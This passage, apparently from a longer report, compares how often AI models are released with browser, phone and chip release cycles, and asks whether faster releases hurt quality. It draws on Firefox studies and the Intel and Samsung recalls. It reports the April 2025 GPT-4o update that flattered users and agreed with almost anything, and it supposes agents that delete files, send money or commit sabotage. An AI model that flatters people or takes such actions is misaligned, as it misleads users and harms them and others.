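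OpenAI's releases showed the opposite pattern. GPT-5.5, the new base model, gained 2.2 points over GPT-5.4, no more than the average release in that series, so it accounts for only a fifth of the progress from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6. A new base may produce gains later, in the refreshes built on it. Still, a new generation isn't reliably a bigger step than a refresh, which makes the generation row of the first table less impressive.

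Faster releases could exaggerate progress on the index, since an improvement shows up only when a company releases it. Epoch AI checked for this by drawing straight lines between record-setting models, so that a busy month would not count as a jump, and still found the acceleration. It also found acceleration in two of three other measures. The exception was WeirdML, a test that allows only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools. The measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and companies can train models on the results, so the pace of progress in other kinds of work may not have doubled.

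Tunguz also counts only jumps of at least three points in the best score on Artificial Analysis' index. Across the whole industry, these jumps typically came about three and a half months apart, so even by this stricter count, large improvements in AI come much more often than new phones.

### How long does a version stay in use?

AI models now have a half-life of six weeks, according to figures from the web company Vercel reported in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026). Most of the traffic in Vercel's data went to models less than two months old. The data come from Vercel's AI Gateway, a service that lets software developers send requests to many models. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*, the service handles tens of trillions of tokens across hundreds of models.

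The half-life shouldn't be read as a steady decay. If a model's use halved every six weeks, it would be at about 0.15% of its original level after 56 weeks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, was that old in mid-November 2026, and Vercel's *AI model leaderboards* (2026) show that 10.2% of the teams on the gateway had used it in the previous three months, slightly more than had used the new Opus 5.5. These figures count teams, not traffic, so a model's use can fall quickly even while many teams still use it. Developers probably move their heaviest work to new models quickly and leave old ones running where they are good enough.

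Gateway customers also switch models unusually readily, since the service sells easy switching. Other companies need longer. GitLab's *Model Migration Process*, written for the software company's own engineers, allows one to two weeks for moving a feature to a newer model from the same provider and one to two months for a more complex change. A team that took two months would finish just as the next Opus came out.

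Scientists keep using models for much longer. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked 62 language models through more than 108,000 papers, counting only papers that used a model to produce their results. Use of a model typically rose, peaked and then fell. It peaked after about four years for models released in 2019 and about 18 months for those released in 2023. A model's lifespan, defined as the time its use stays above half its peak, was 23% shorter with each later release year, a rate that halves lifespans in under three years.

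The most recent figures are the least reliable. Trišović fitted a curve to each model's yearly counts, and models from 2023 had only three years of data by the end of 2025. A curve of that type can pass through any three points, so it can easily show a peak where there is only noise. The fall from 2019 to 2022 is based on longer records, and Trišović found that the trend held without the youngest models.

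AI models are replaced more like software than like phones or chips. Chrome replaces each version after two weeks, and most people never notice. Phone owners keep a phone for about four years and skip most of the launches in between, whereas AI developers on Vercel's gateway skip few model launches. But replacing a phone costs hundreds of dollars, while a developer can often try a new model by changing a line of code.

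This is also why customer loyalty figures can mislead. Tunguz reports that models keep from just under 10% to about 40% of their users after five months, compared with around 80% for Facebook and Instagram. Someone who moves from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 counts as a loss for the first model but is still Anthropic's customer. Similarly, Chrome users move to a new version every two weeks but remain Google's users.

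Leading AI models are also replaced quickly, though not always by a rival's model. Tunguz puts a model's average time in the lead at 41 days. In Epoch AI's data, a new model took the record 12 times between September 2024 and June 2026, or once every 53 days. Seven of those times, OpenAI beat its own previous best. The lead passed from one company to another the other five times, about once every four months.

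AI companies' retirement schedules have no close match in the other industries. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Opus in January 2026, 22 months after launch, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a month later, 12 months after launch. OpenAI stopped offering GPT-4.5 to outside developers in July 2025, less than five months after releasing it. By length alone, AI models are again somewhere in the middle. Samsung promises seven years of updates for the Galaxy S26, while Mozilla supports an ordinary Firefox version for two weeks and an extended-support one for about a year.

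Phones and browsers still work after their updates stop, though an old browser may be unsafe. But when a company retires a model that runs only on its servers, customers can no longer use it. Trišović points out that this breaks researchers' tools and prevents others from repeating their work. If a model can be downloaded, however, anyone with a copy can keep running it.

### How does AI compare with other young industries?

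AI chatbots have been a mass-market product for four years, counting from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Chrome and the iPhone are much older, and industries often slow down as they age. Browsers and graphics chips in the 1990s may therefore be a better baseline.

The two-month interval between Opus releases is about a third of Nvidia's six months between graphics chips in the late 1990s, and a fifth of Netscape's ten months between main versions. The difference nearly disappears for new designs, since Nvidia took 12 to 18 months and OpenAI takes 9 to 14.

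Much of the difference in how often products are refreshed is probably due to delivery. Netscape's users had to download a new browser over a slow telephone line or get it on a disc, and Nvidia had to have its chips manufactured. Once Google could update Chrome silently over fast connections, it moved to a six-week release cycle, which is shorter than Opus's is now. A young industry with modern delivery might well have released as often as AI companies do, but no 1990s industry had modern delivery, so they can't be used to test this.

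Browsers and graphics chips had both reached a turning point by the age AI is now. Netscape agreed to sell itself to AOL in November 1998, four years after releasing its first browser. 3dfx sold its business to Nvidia about four years after releasing its first graphics cards for PCs. Releases then slowed in both industries.

Two cases are too few to establish a general pattern, and there is little sign of a similar shake-out among the leading AI developers. In mid-August 2026, the best models from Google, xAI, Meta, Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek were five to seven points below the record on Epoch AI's index. At 14 points a year, that gap is four to six months of progress. If most of these companies dropped out and release intervals then lengthened, that would be much better evidence that competition speeds up releases than the current pace is.

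### Three readings of the record

Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told CNN that AI models were "launching far, far faster than once a year". CNN contrasted them with phones, and AI models clearly do launch more often than phones. But Chrome has also had new releases far more than once a year ever since its launch, so this pace doesn't set AI apart from other software.

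I find the amount of progress more convincing evidence that AI is exceptional than any count of launches. At the AI companies, releases became more frequent and measured progress per year more than doubled. Mozilla, by contrast, doesn't expect its faster schedule to double the number of new features. Phone and processor makers showed nothing similar over the same years, and Nvidia's largest recent gains come partly from putting more silicon in each package. The evidence for AI depends heavily on one index, however, and on tasks that computers can check.

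The opposing view is that AI models are ordinary software with large version numbers. The refresh row supports this view, as do the quick turnover and the detectors that recognised 18 of 20 new versions from their predecessors' writing. Leo Gebbie, an analyst at CCS Insight, told CNN that advances in AI were becoming more incremental and harder to present to customers as significant. A one-point gain, like that of Opus 4.7, is the kind of update a browser maker would install overnight without an announcement.

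But small steps can add up quickly. Five OpenAI releases in eleven months improved the models about as much as the two years from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 did, while nobody has shown that five Chrome versions amount to a new kind of browser. The "ordinary software" view describes very well how AI companies deliver their models, but it is less useful for explaining why the models improve so fast.

Others would say that the products are too different to compare, and this is partly right. AI has no usable patch row, browsers have no regular generations, and index points can't be converted into chip speeds. A new base model and a new chip architecture are alike only in that each is the deepest change its maker regularly makes.

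This objection doesn't rule out every comparison, because some don't need a common unit. A threefold speed-up and the share of progress that comes from refreshes are both ratios, so they can be compared between browsers and models. The objection also counts against both of the other views. If no baseline applies, nobody can call AI's pace unusual or use it as evidence of unusual competition.

Daniel Keum of Columbia Business School told CNN that because customers aren't locked in, a company that falls slightly behind can catch up and win them back, so being late does it less harm. Vercel likewise sees no loyalty to particular labs among users of open models. But a late company also loses customers faster when they aren't loyal, so the lack of loyalty could lead companies to release either earlier or later.

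### Baselines that AI itself is moving

Demand for AI drove Nvidia's yearly release schedule, and AI tools that find faults may have encouraged shorter browser release cycles. Comparing AI with these industries today therefore means comparing it partly with its own effects.

When AI speeds up a slower industry, AI's own release pace looks less unusual even if it hasn't changed. Nvidia launched Hopper 22 months after Ampere, about twelve times the current gap between Opus models. It now launches a main data-centre product every year, about six times that gap, so AI would seem half as exceptional to someone comparing only headline launches. Browsers already released faster than AI models, and Chrome's faster cycle makes AI look slower still. The gap between Opus models was twice as long as Chrome's when Chrome released every four weeks, and is now four times as long.

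The simplest correction is to use baselines from before AI could have affected them. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Chrome and Firefox released new versions every four weeks, phone makers updated their main models once a year, and AMD and Nvidia released new chip designs about every two years. Compared with those schedules, a two-month AI model refresh still falls between browsers and phones, and new base models still arrive about twice as often as new chip designs. Changes in the baselines therefore don't alter the main results. Phones and processors are the most useful checks because their schedules have hardly changed since 2022.

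Later comparisons will be harder to correct. If AI tools let every software company release twice as often, AI models would look ordinary beside other software even if they came out quickly. A comparison with 2022 schedules would still reveal the change, but not whether tougher competition or better tools had caused it. The influence also runs in both directions, since AI companies train their models on Nvidia's chips and getting better chips sooner may help them release models sooner.

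## What happened to quality when releases sped up, and does that carry over to AI?

Firefox didn't become clearly buggier or less secure when Mozilla switched from yearly to six-week releases in 2011, though it crashed sooner after starting and far fewer volunteers tested it. Mozilla still gave each version twelve weeks of testing, measured crashes automatically, and could switch off a feature that misbehaved. AI companies have some of these safeguards, but they find it harder to notice a bad release, and a later correction can't undo some of the harm a model might do.

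### Crashes and bugs before and after the switch

*Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* (Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues) uses the crash reports that Firefox sends to Mozilla to compare versions from the year before the switch to faster releases with versions from the year after. *Understanding the impact of rapid releases on software quality* (Khomh, Adams and colleagues, 2014) repeats the analysis and adds code records and interviews. The data cover 25 versions from the old schedule and 11 from the new one, counting small updates.

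A version that people use for a year collects more bug reports than one they use for six weeks, so both studies divided the number of bugs by the number of days until the next release.

| | Old schedule | Six-week schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Crash-related bugs reported per day | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Crashes per day | No significant difference | No significant difference |
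| Median time from start-up to crash | About 11 minutes | About 6 minutes |
| Median time to fix a bug found after release | 16 days | 6 days |
| Share of those bugs fixed | At least half, in almost every version | Under half, in every version |

The third row includes only sessions that ended in a crash, so it doesn't show that Firefox crashed more often. Two Mozilla engineers commented on the results. One said that the drop came around Firefox 4, the last version on the old schedule, and was probably due to other changes in that version. The other suspected the new way of working, in which Mozilla had about 30 experimental branches of the code at a time and faults appeared when developers merged them.

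The engineers weren't surprised that Mozilla fixed a smaller share of bugs after it sped up releases. Under the old schedule, developers had a year or more to fix both easy and hard bugs before the next main version. With less time, they fixed the easy ones and left the hard ones for later versions.

Part of the apparent speedup in fixes may come from the crash data ending in December 2011. A bug from that autumn that took four months to fix might not have been counted among the fixed bugs, and leaving out such slow fixes would make the typical fix look quicker.

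The first two rows are also weaker evidence than they seem because they include only 11 versions on the new schedule. They make a large increase in bugs or crashes unlikely, but a small one could have gone unnoticed.

### Fewer tests, run more often

In *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing*, Mäntylä, Khomh and colleagues examined 312,502 test runs from 2006 to 2012. The tests were mostly manual and checked features users would notice. In one, the tester visited two websites to see whether the Back and Forward buttons worked.

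| | Old schedule | Six-week schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Median test runs per day | 51 | 127 |
| Different tests run on a version | Almost 1,100 (Firefox 4) | 270 (Firefox 5), falling to 100 (Firefox 12) |
| Individual testers, all versions | 6,010 | 105 |
| Operating systems tested per version | 12 to 17 | 9 for most versions |

A Mozilla engineer said the team had to "cut the fat" and concentrate on the parts most likely to fail. Testers repeated a fixed set of checks on fragile features and added others for recent faults and risky new work. The engineer considered this focus a strength, but Mozilla also lost volunteers, whose computers and habits had been more like those of ordinary users. Mozilla nearly doubled its team of contractors to compensate, but it often heard about problems only after release, so the first ordinary users to get a new version were in effect testing it.

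Some of these changes might have happened anyway, as volunteers lost interest or moved to other Mozilla projects, so Mäntylä and colleagues adjusted for the date of each release and the time since the previous one. The shorter intervals explained the rise in daily test runs, but the drops in the number of testers and in different tests per day were still linked to the new release process.

The figures leave out most of Mozilla's automated tests, so they overstate how much testing shrank overall. Tests of Firefox in languages other than English, for example, largely disappeared from the data because Mozilla had automated them.

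### Did faster releases make Firefox less secure?

New code usually contains new faults, and each six-week version of Firefox added about 290,000 lines on average. In *Moving Targets*, Clark, Collis and colleagues tested whether the added code made the browser easier to attack. They compared ordinary versions with the extended-support versions available at the same time, whose updates added only about 4,700 lines each.

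The ordinary versions had 465 publicly reported security faults and the extended-support ones had 420. All but 45 of the 465 affected both. Someone who gave up new features for the safety of an extended-support version would therefore have avoided only about a tenth of the known faults.

This comparison is stronger than a before-and-after one because both kinds of Firefox faced the same attackers in the same months. But the two weren't fully separate, because Mozilla updated the extended-support version from Firefox 10 to Firefox 17 during the study, bringing in everything added in between. A fault introduced in Firefox 12 and found after that update would count as shared, even though it came from the fast schedule.

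Clark and colleagues also traced when faults entered the code. Of 617 reported since the switch, 16% came from code that Mozilla added under the new schedule. People found fewer than half of those while the version that introduced them was still current. The researchers suggest that attackers need time to learn unfamiliar code, and that a newer version may replace it before they do.

The number of reported faults rose from an average of 22 every six weeks before the switch to faster releases to 30 after it. Most of the faults were in older code, so the new features can't explain most of the rise. The count also excludes any faults that attackers found and kept to themselves. The study is good evidence that fast releases didn't cause a security disaster, but weaker evidence that they protected anyone.

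### Faster fixes that took longer to arrive

da Costa, McIntosh and colleagues, in *The Impact of Switching to a Rapid Release Cycle*, followed 72,114 Firefox bugs and requested improvements from report to release. Their data run to September 2014, nearly three years longer than the crash data, and include problems that didn't cause crashes.

Under the new schedule, developers finished the median fix in 6 days instead of 9. The crash studies found a much larger drop, from 16 days to 6. The difference is consistent with the earlier data having made fixes look too quick, but the two comparisons also cover different kinds of bug. Once finished, the fix took 104 days to reach ordinary users, up from 54.

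Mozilla's test channels account for almost all of that wait. The average wait for the next cut-off is three weeks and testing takes another twelve, for a total of 15 weeks, or 105 days.

Fixes generally reached Firefox users sooner under the old schedule because Mozilla put many of them into small updates between its yearly versions. Including those updates, Firefox releases came about every 40 days before the switch and every 42 days after it. But fixes that had to wait for a main version reached users sooner under the new schedule, and waiting times became much more predictable.

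Users installed new versions faster, too. After Firefox 8 came out, the older versions' share of crash reports fell below half within three weeks, compared with seven to nine weeks after Firefox 3.6, 4 and 5. A fix protects only the people who install it, so faster installation made up for some of the delay.

### How far one project's history can take us

Comparing Firefox with itself avoids the differences in code, staff and users between two companies, but it can't separate the effect of the schedule from everything else that changed in 2011. Firefox 4 had a new interface, Mozilla started projects to reduce memory use and crashes, and the average number of people changing the code each month rose from 145 to 227. One engineer called Firefox 4 a time of crisis for Mozilla, so the year before the switch may not have been a normal one.

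In *Does the duration of rapid release cycles affect the bug handling activity?*, Jansen, Abou Khalil and colleagues (2021) studied 420 open-source projects that already released often, with a median of ten days between releases. Projects with shorter intervals didn't fix a significantly smaller share of their bugs or take significantly longer to fix them. The study measured how projects dealt with bugs but didn't measure how much harm the bugs did.

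The Firefox results also come from a schedule with plenty of testing. Mozilla now develops and tests each version in under five weeks, so the evidence from 2011 to 2014 can't show that today's schedule is equally safe. For AI, too, these studies support frequent releases only if developers still test each version for much longer than the interval between releases.

### Intel's 1.13 GHz Pentium III

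In two well-known cases, a hardware launch went wrong while the company was trying to beat a rival. In both, the technical fault is much better documented than the claim that haste caused it.

Intel introduced the 1.13 GHz Pentium III on 31 July 2000 as the world's fastest PC processor (Intel, 2000). It recalled the chip four weeks later, after reviewers found that some samples couldn't finish a standard speed test or compile the core of the Linux operating system. According to *AMD revs up Athlon as Intel stumbles* (Wade, 2000), Intel reproduced the failure and said it depended on temperature and on which programs were running. The failure seemed to involve one particular circuit.

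The fault was easy to miss. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Admits Problems With Pentium III 1.13 GHz*, all three samples that reviewers compared failed to compile Linux, though one had passed AnandTech's usual tests. AnandTech said that chips running at their rated speed had always compiled Linux before, while chips that users ran above their rated speed often failed. This suggests that Intel was selling the chip at a speed too close to its limit.

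There is good evidence that AMD had been hurrying Intel. *Most Significant Bits*, a trade-news column, reported in December 1999 that Intel had not planned to go beyond 733 MHz until the new year, but had suddenly brought forward a 750 MHz chip and announced an 800 MHz one before it had shipped significant quantities. In March 2000, MicroDesign Resources wrote that AMD was pushing Intel faster than Intel would have liked.

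AnandTech gave its opinion in an editorial that pressure from AMD had led Intel to release a chip that wasn't ready, but it had no internal documents showing that Intel had skipped or shortened a test. Krewell (2000), in *Intel Recalls 1.13GHz Pentium III*, blamed the ageing design, which had reached its limit on that manufacturing process. The two explanations are compatible, since a company without a fast rival would have had less reason to push an old design that far.

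Intel planned to bring the chip back after about two months, with more testing and better screening for bad chips at the factory. The recall was small because Intel had shipped very few. Intel had already brought the launch of the 1 GHz version forward by months in the same race with AMD, but it said that version didn't have the fault, and it didn't recall it.

### Samsung's Galaxy Note 7

The Note 7 went on sale on 19 August 2016, four weeks before the iPhone 7. Some soon caught fire, and on 2 September Samsung offered replacements with batteries from a second supplier (Humrick, 2017, *Samsung Reveals Root Cause of Galaxy Note7 Battery Fires*). Some of the replacements also caught fire, so Samsung stopped making the phone and recalled all of them, at a cost of more than $2 billion.

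Samsung hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate, and White (2017), in *Samsung Recall Support Note7 Investigation Root Cause Analysis*, described two separate faults:

- The first supplier's battery pouch was too small for its contents, which damaged one of the electrodes at a corner. Investigators found this damage in every cell they examined from that supplier.
- The second supplier's welding left sharp points, some of them tall enough to reach the opposite electrode. Some cells also lacked the protective tape that should have covered the weld.

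Exponent found no fault in the phone's own circuits that could have caused the fires. Its presentation doesn't mention haste.

The claim that Samsung rushed the original phone comes mostly from unnamed sources, who told Bloomberg that Samsung had pressed suppliers to meet tighter deadlines than usual, according to Fortune (2016). AppleInsider adds that Samsung wanted to bring the launch forward by ten days after its managers heard that the next iPhone would have no major improvements. *How Samsung Tripped on Quality Control in Its Rush to Beat Apple* (Toh, 2016) reports that Samsung had been launching its main phones about a month earlier since 2015. Those earlier launches had helped Samsung earn its best quarterly profit in more than two years, so they had not always gone badly.

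The evidence that haste caused the battery defects is stronger for the replacement phones. Exponent found nothing wrong with the second supplier's early cells, and the bad welds appeared only in cells made later, once Samsung needed replacements. MPR News' *Samsung pins blame on batteries for Galaxy Note 7 fires* (2017) reports that Samsung partly blamed the rush to replace the first phones, and MIT Technology Review's *Samsung Explains the Details Behind the Galaxy Note 7’s Fiery End* calls the new batteries hastily built.

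Even there, more time might not have been enough without better checks. The pouch fault was in every battery examined, but few of the phones caught fire, so ten more days of ordinary use might not have revealed it. An X-ray might have revealed it, and after the recall Samsung introduced eight battery checks, including X-ray inspection (Samsung, 2017).

These two recalls can't show how often haste leads to failure, because the launches are famous for going wrong and nobody keeps a similar list of rushed launches that went well. But the recalls do show why hardware makers have more to fear from haste. Samsung had to collect millions of phones, and its first quick fix introduced a new fault.

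### Five conditions for fast releases

Browser makers managed to release quickly because of how they built, tested and delivered their software. AI companies meet these conditions only in part:

| Condition | Browsers | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes | Developers can change one feature and leave the rest alone | Gains per release are often small, but new training can change behaviour anywhere |
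| Staged channels | Each version goes to larger and larger groups | Companies use outside testers, previews and limited launches, with no common schedule |
| Measured failures | The browser reports its own crashes | Outages are easy to measure, but bad advice is not |
| Quick reversal | Developers can switch off one feature | A company can restore a whole earlier model on its own servers |
| A slow version | An extended-support version gets security fixes for about a year | Customers can often keep using a dated version until the company retires it |

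The first condition is the hardest for AI companies to meet. In browsers, the size of a code change helps show how risky it is. *Is It Safe to Uplift This Patch?* (Castelluccio, An and Khomh, 2017) examined 7,267 requests to rush Firefox changes past some or all of the usual test channels, about ten a day over two years. The rushed changes that caused new faults tended to be larger than the others, so managers knew which ones to examine most carefully. AI developers have no equally simple warning sign. A short round of extra training can change how a model talks to people while leaving its benchmark scores almost the same.

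Mozilla keeps repairing its extended-support version, whereas a dated version of an AI model normally stays unchanged, faults included. That stability suits a company that has tested its product with one particular model, but it does little for safety.

### The GPT-4o reversal

OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 tested several of these conditions. The update reached ChatGPT users on 25 April, and many soon noticed that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced the problem. On 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

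That was far faster than either hardware recall, and users didn't have to return or install anything. AI companies have an advantage here over browser makers, who depend on people restarting their browsers.

The tests before release worked much less well. OpenAI said in two public posts that its standard evaluations had looked good and that a small group of users had liked the new version in a trial. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific launch test for flattery, and it released the version because of the good results.

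A staged release can fail in this way even if the company follows every step. More crashes are always a bad sign in a browser trial, but a trial that measures whether people like a model may give a flattering one higher marks, because people enjoy flattery, at least for a while. The update had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as a new training signal, which OpenAI thought had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The same bias toward flattery could therefore affect both the training and the trial.

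OpenAI said the update combined several changes that had each looked helpful alone but together may have made the model flatter users. A Mozilla engineer had described a similar problem, in which faults appeared when separate projects were combined. Mozilla could switch off one project's code, but OpenAI couldn't remove the flattery and keep the rest of the update, so it went back to the old model.

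OpenAI then said it would treat behaviour problems as reasons to stop a launch, even when its measurements looked good, and that it planned an opt-in early test phase for users. Both changes would bring its process closer to Mozilla's. The test phase would help only if OpenAI also listened to testers who disliked a model that most people enjoyed.

### How long do AI companies test before release?

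Two weeks before that update, the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the process, reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests on its newest models from months to days. They said some testers would have less than a week with the reasoning model o3, compared with the six months testers had with GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

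Most of this relies on unnamed sources, as the Bloomberg report on Samsung did, but one outside tester said something similar in public. METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time and with only simple software tools around the model, and it thought more effort might have revealed stronger abilities.

A GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. Recent Claude Opus releases have been about two months apart. A company can release that often and still test each model for longer by overlapping its versions, as Mozilla did, but it would risk building the next model on one with a problem that testers hadn't yet found.

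Automation can shorten testing without making it worse, but only for problems people already know how to measure. The GPT-4o update passed its automated tests because none of them measured flattery. Mozilla's testing also had gaps after it sped up releases. Its remaining testers ran more checks per day on fewer parts of the browser, and problems elsewhere were more likely to be found after release.

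The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra for extra safety tests, so pressure to release doesn't always cut testing short, but one delay doesn't show how long testers normally get. Even the time between the end of training and release would give only an upper limit on testing time. The seven months between GPT-4's training and launch, for example, also included improving the model and preparing the product.

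Access to some major AI releases has become more gradual. Mozilla, for example, searched Firefox for faults with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and DeepSeek offered a preview of V4 months before the final models. By contrast, GPT-5.5 reached outside developers one day after ChatGPT users, which was too short a gap to learn much from the first group.

A public preview can reveal ordinary faults, but it also gives any dangerous ability the model has to every user, including those who want to misuse it. Early access for a few trusted organisations keeps the ability away from most attackers while defenders repair their own software. Readers can't tell from a single date for "early access" which of these a company has done.

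### Harms that a later patch can't undo

A browser patch doesn't undo all the damage either. If an attacker has already stolen a password through a security flaw, the patch won't get it back. But the patch stops the same attack on everyone who installs it, and people who fear the attack have good reason to install it.

A dangerous AI model can create the opposite incentive. If a company releases a model that people can download and later finds that it helps them make weapons or break into computers, the people most interested in those abilities will keep the old copy. The company can publish a safer version but can't make anyone switch to it. The same would be true if someone stole a model the company had kept on its own servers.

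Restoring an earlier version is more useful when the model runs only on the company's servers, but it still leaves several kinds of harm in place:

- **Dangerous knowledge.** If a model has explained how to make a weapon, its user still has the explanation.
- **Actions.** A model working as an agent may have sent money, deleted files or attacked another company's systems. The company can stop it from doing so again, but someone else may have to repair the damage.
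- **Influence on people.** Someone may have stopped taking medicine or ended a relationship because a flattering model encouraged them. OpenAI acknowledged that the GPT-4o update raised concerns about mental health, emotional dependence and risky behaviour.

Most faults in AI models aren't this serious. A clumsy writing style or a mistake in a spreadsheet formula is annoying, but a company can correct it in the next release, as a browser maker would. The Firefox studies are a reasonable guide to such faults. We can learn very little from them about rare, severe faults such as sabotage, because they counted bugs and crashes, and even many small crashes aren't as serious as one act of sabotage.

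### The case for small, frequent steps

OpenAI has long argued for releasing models step by step, to give society time to adjust and let people find problems while the models are still fairly weak. Browser makers defend small releases in a similar way.

The GPT-4o episode partly supports this. Within days, users noticed flattery that OpenAI's tests had missed, and OpenAI had a recent version to go back to. If it had released a year of changes together, the flattery might have been harder to trace and the old model might have been a less acceptable replacement. Waiting longer would not have helped much unless someone had used the time to test for flattery.

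Firefox provides only modest evidence that faster releases help a company learn about problems sooner. After Mozilla sped up its releases, the average number of crash-related bugs that people reported per day during testing rose from 2.6 to 10.7. But the median rose only from 1.6 to 1.8, so a few versions with very many reports account for most of the increase. Mozilla also couldn't keep up with all the reports it received. Earlier warnings are useful only if a company has enough people to act on them before the next release.

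The argument is weakest for dangerous abilities, because small steps can add up to a large one, as they did from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6. If testers compare each model only with the one before it, they may never see a jump big enough to worry them. They would do better to test each model against a fixed limit, such as whether it can break into a well-defended network without help.

An AI company that sets a fixed limit on dangerous skills will have trouble keeping to a fixed release date, because it has to move the date if the model fails the test. A browser maker can switch off a faulty feature, but an AI company can't reliably remove a dangerous skill from a trained model without affecting others, though it may be able to block some requests with filters.
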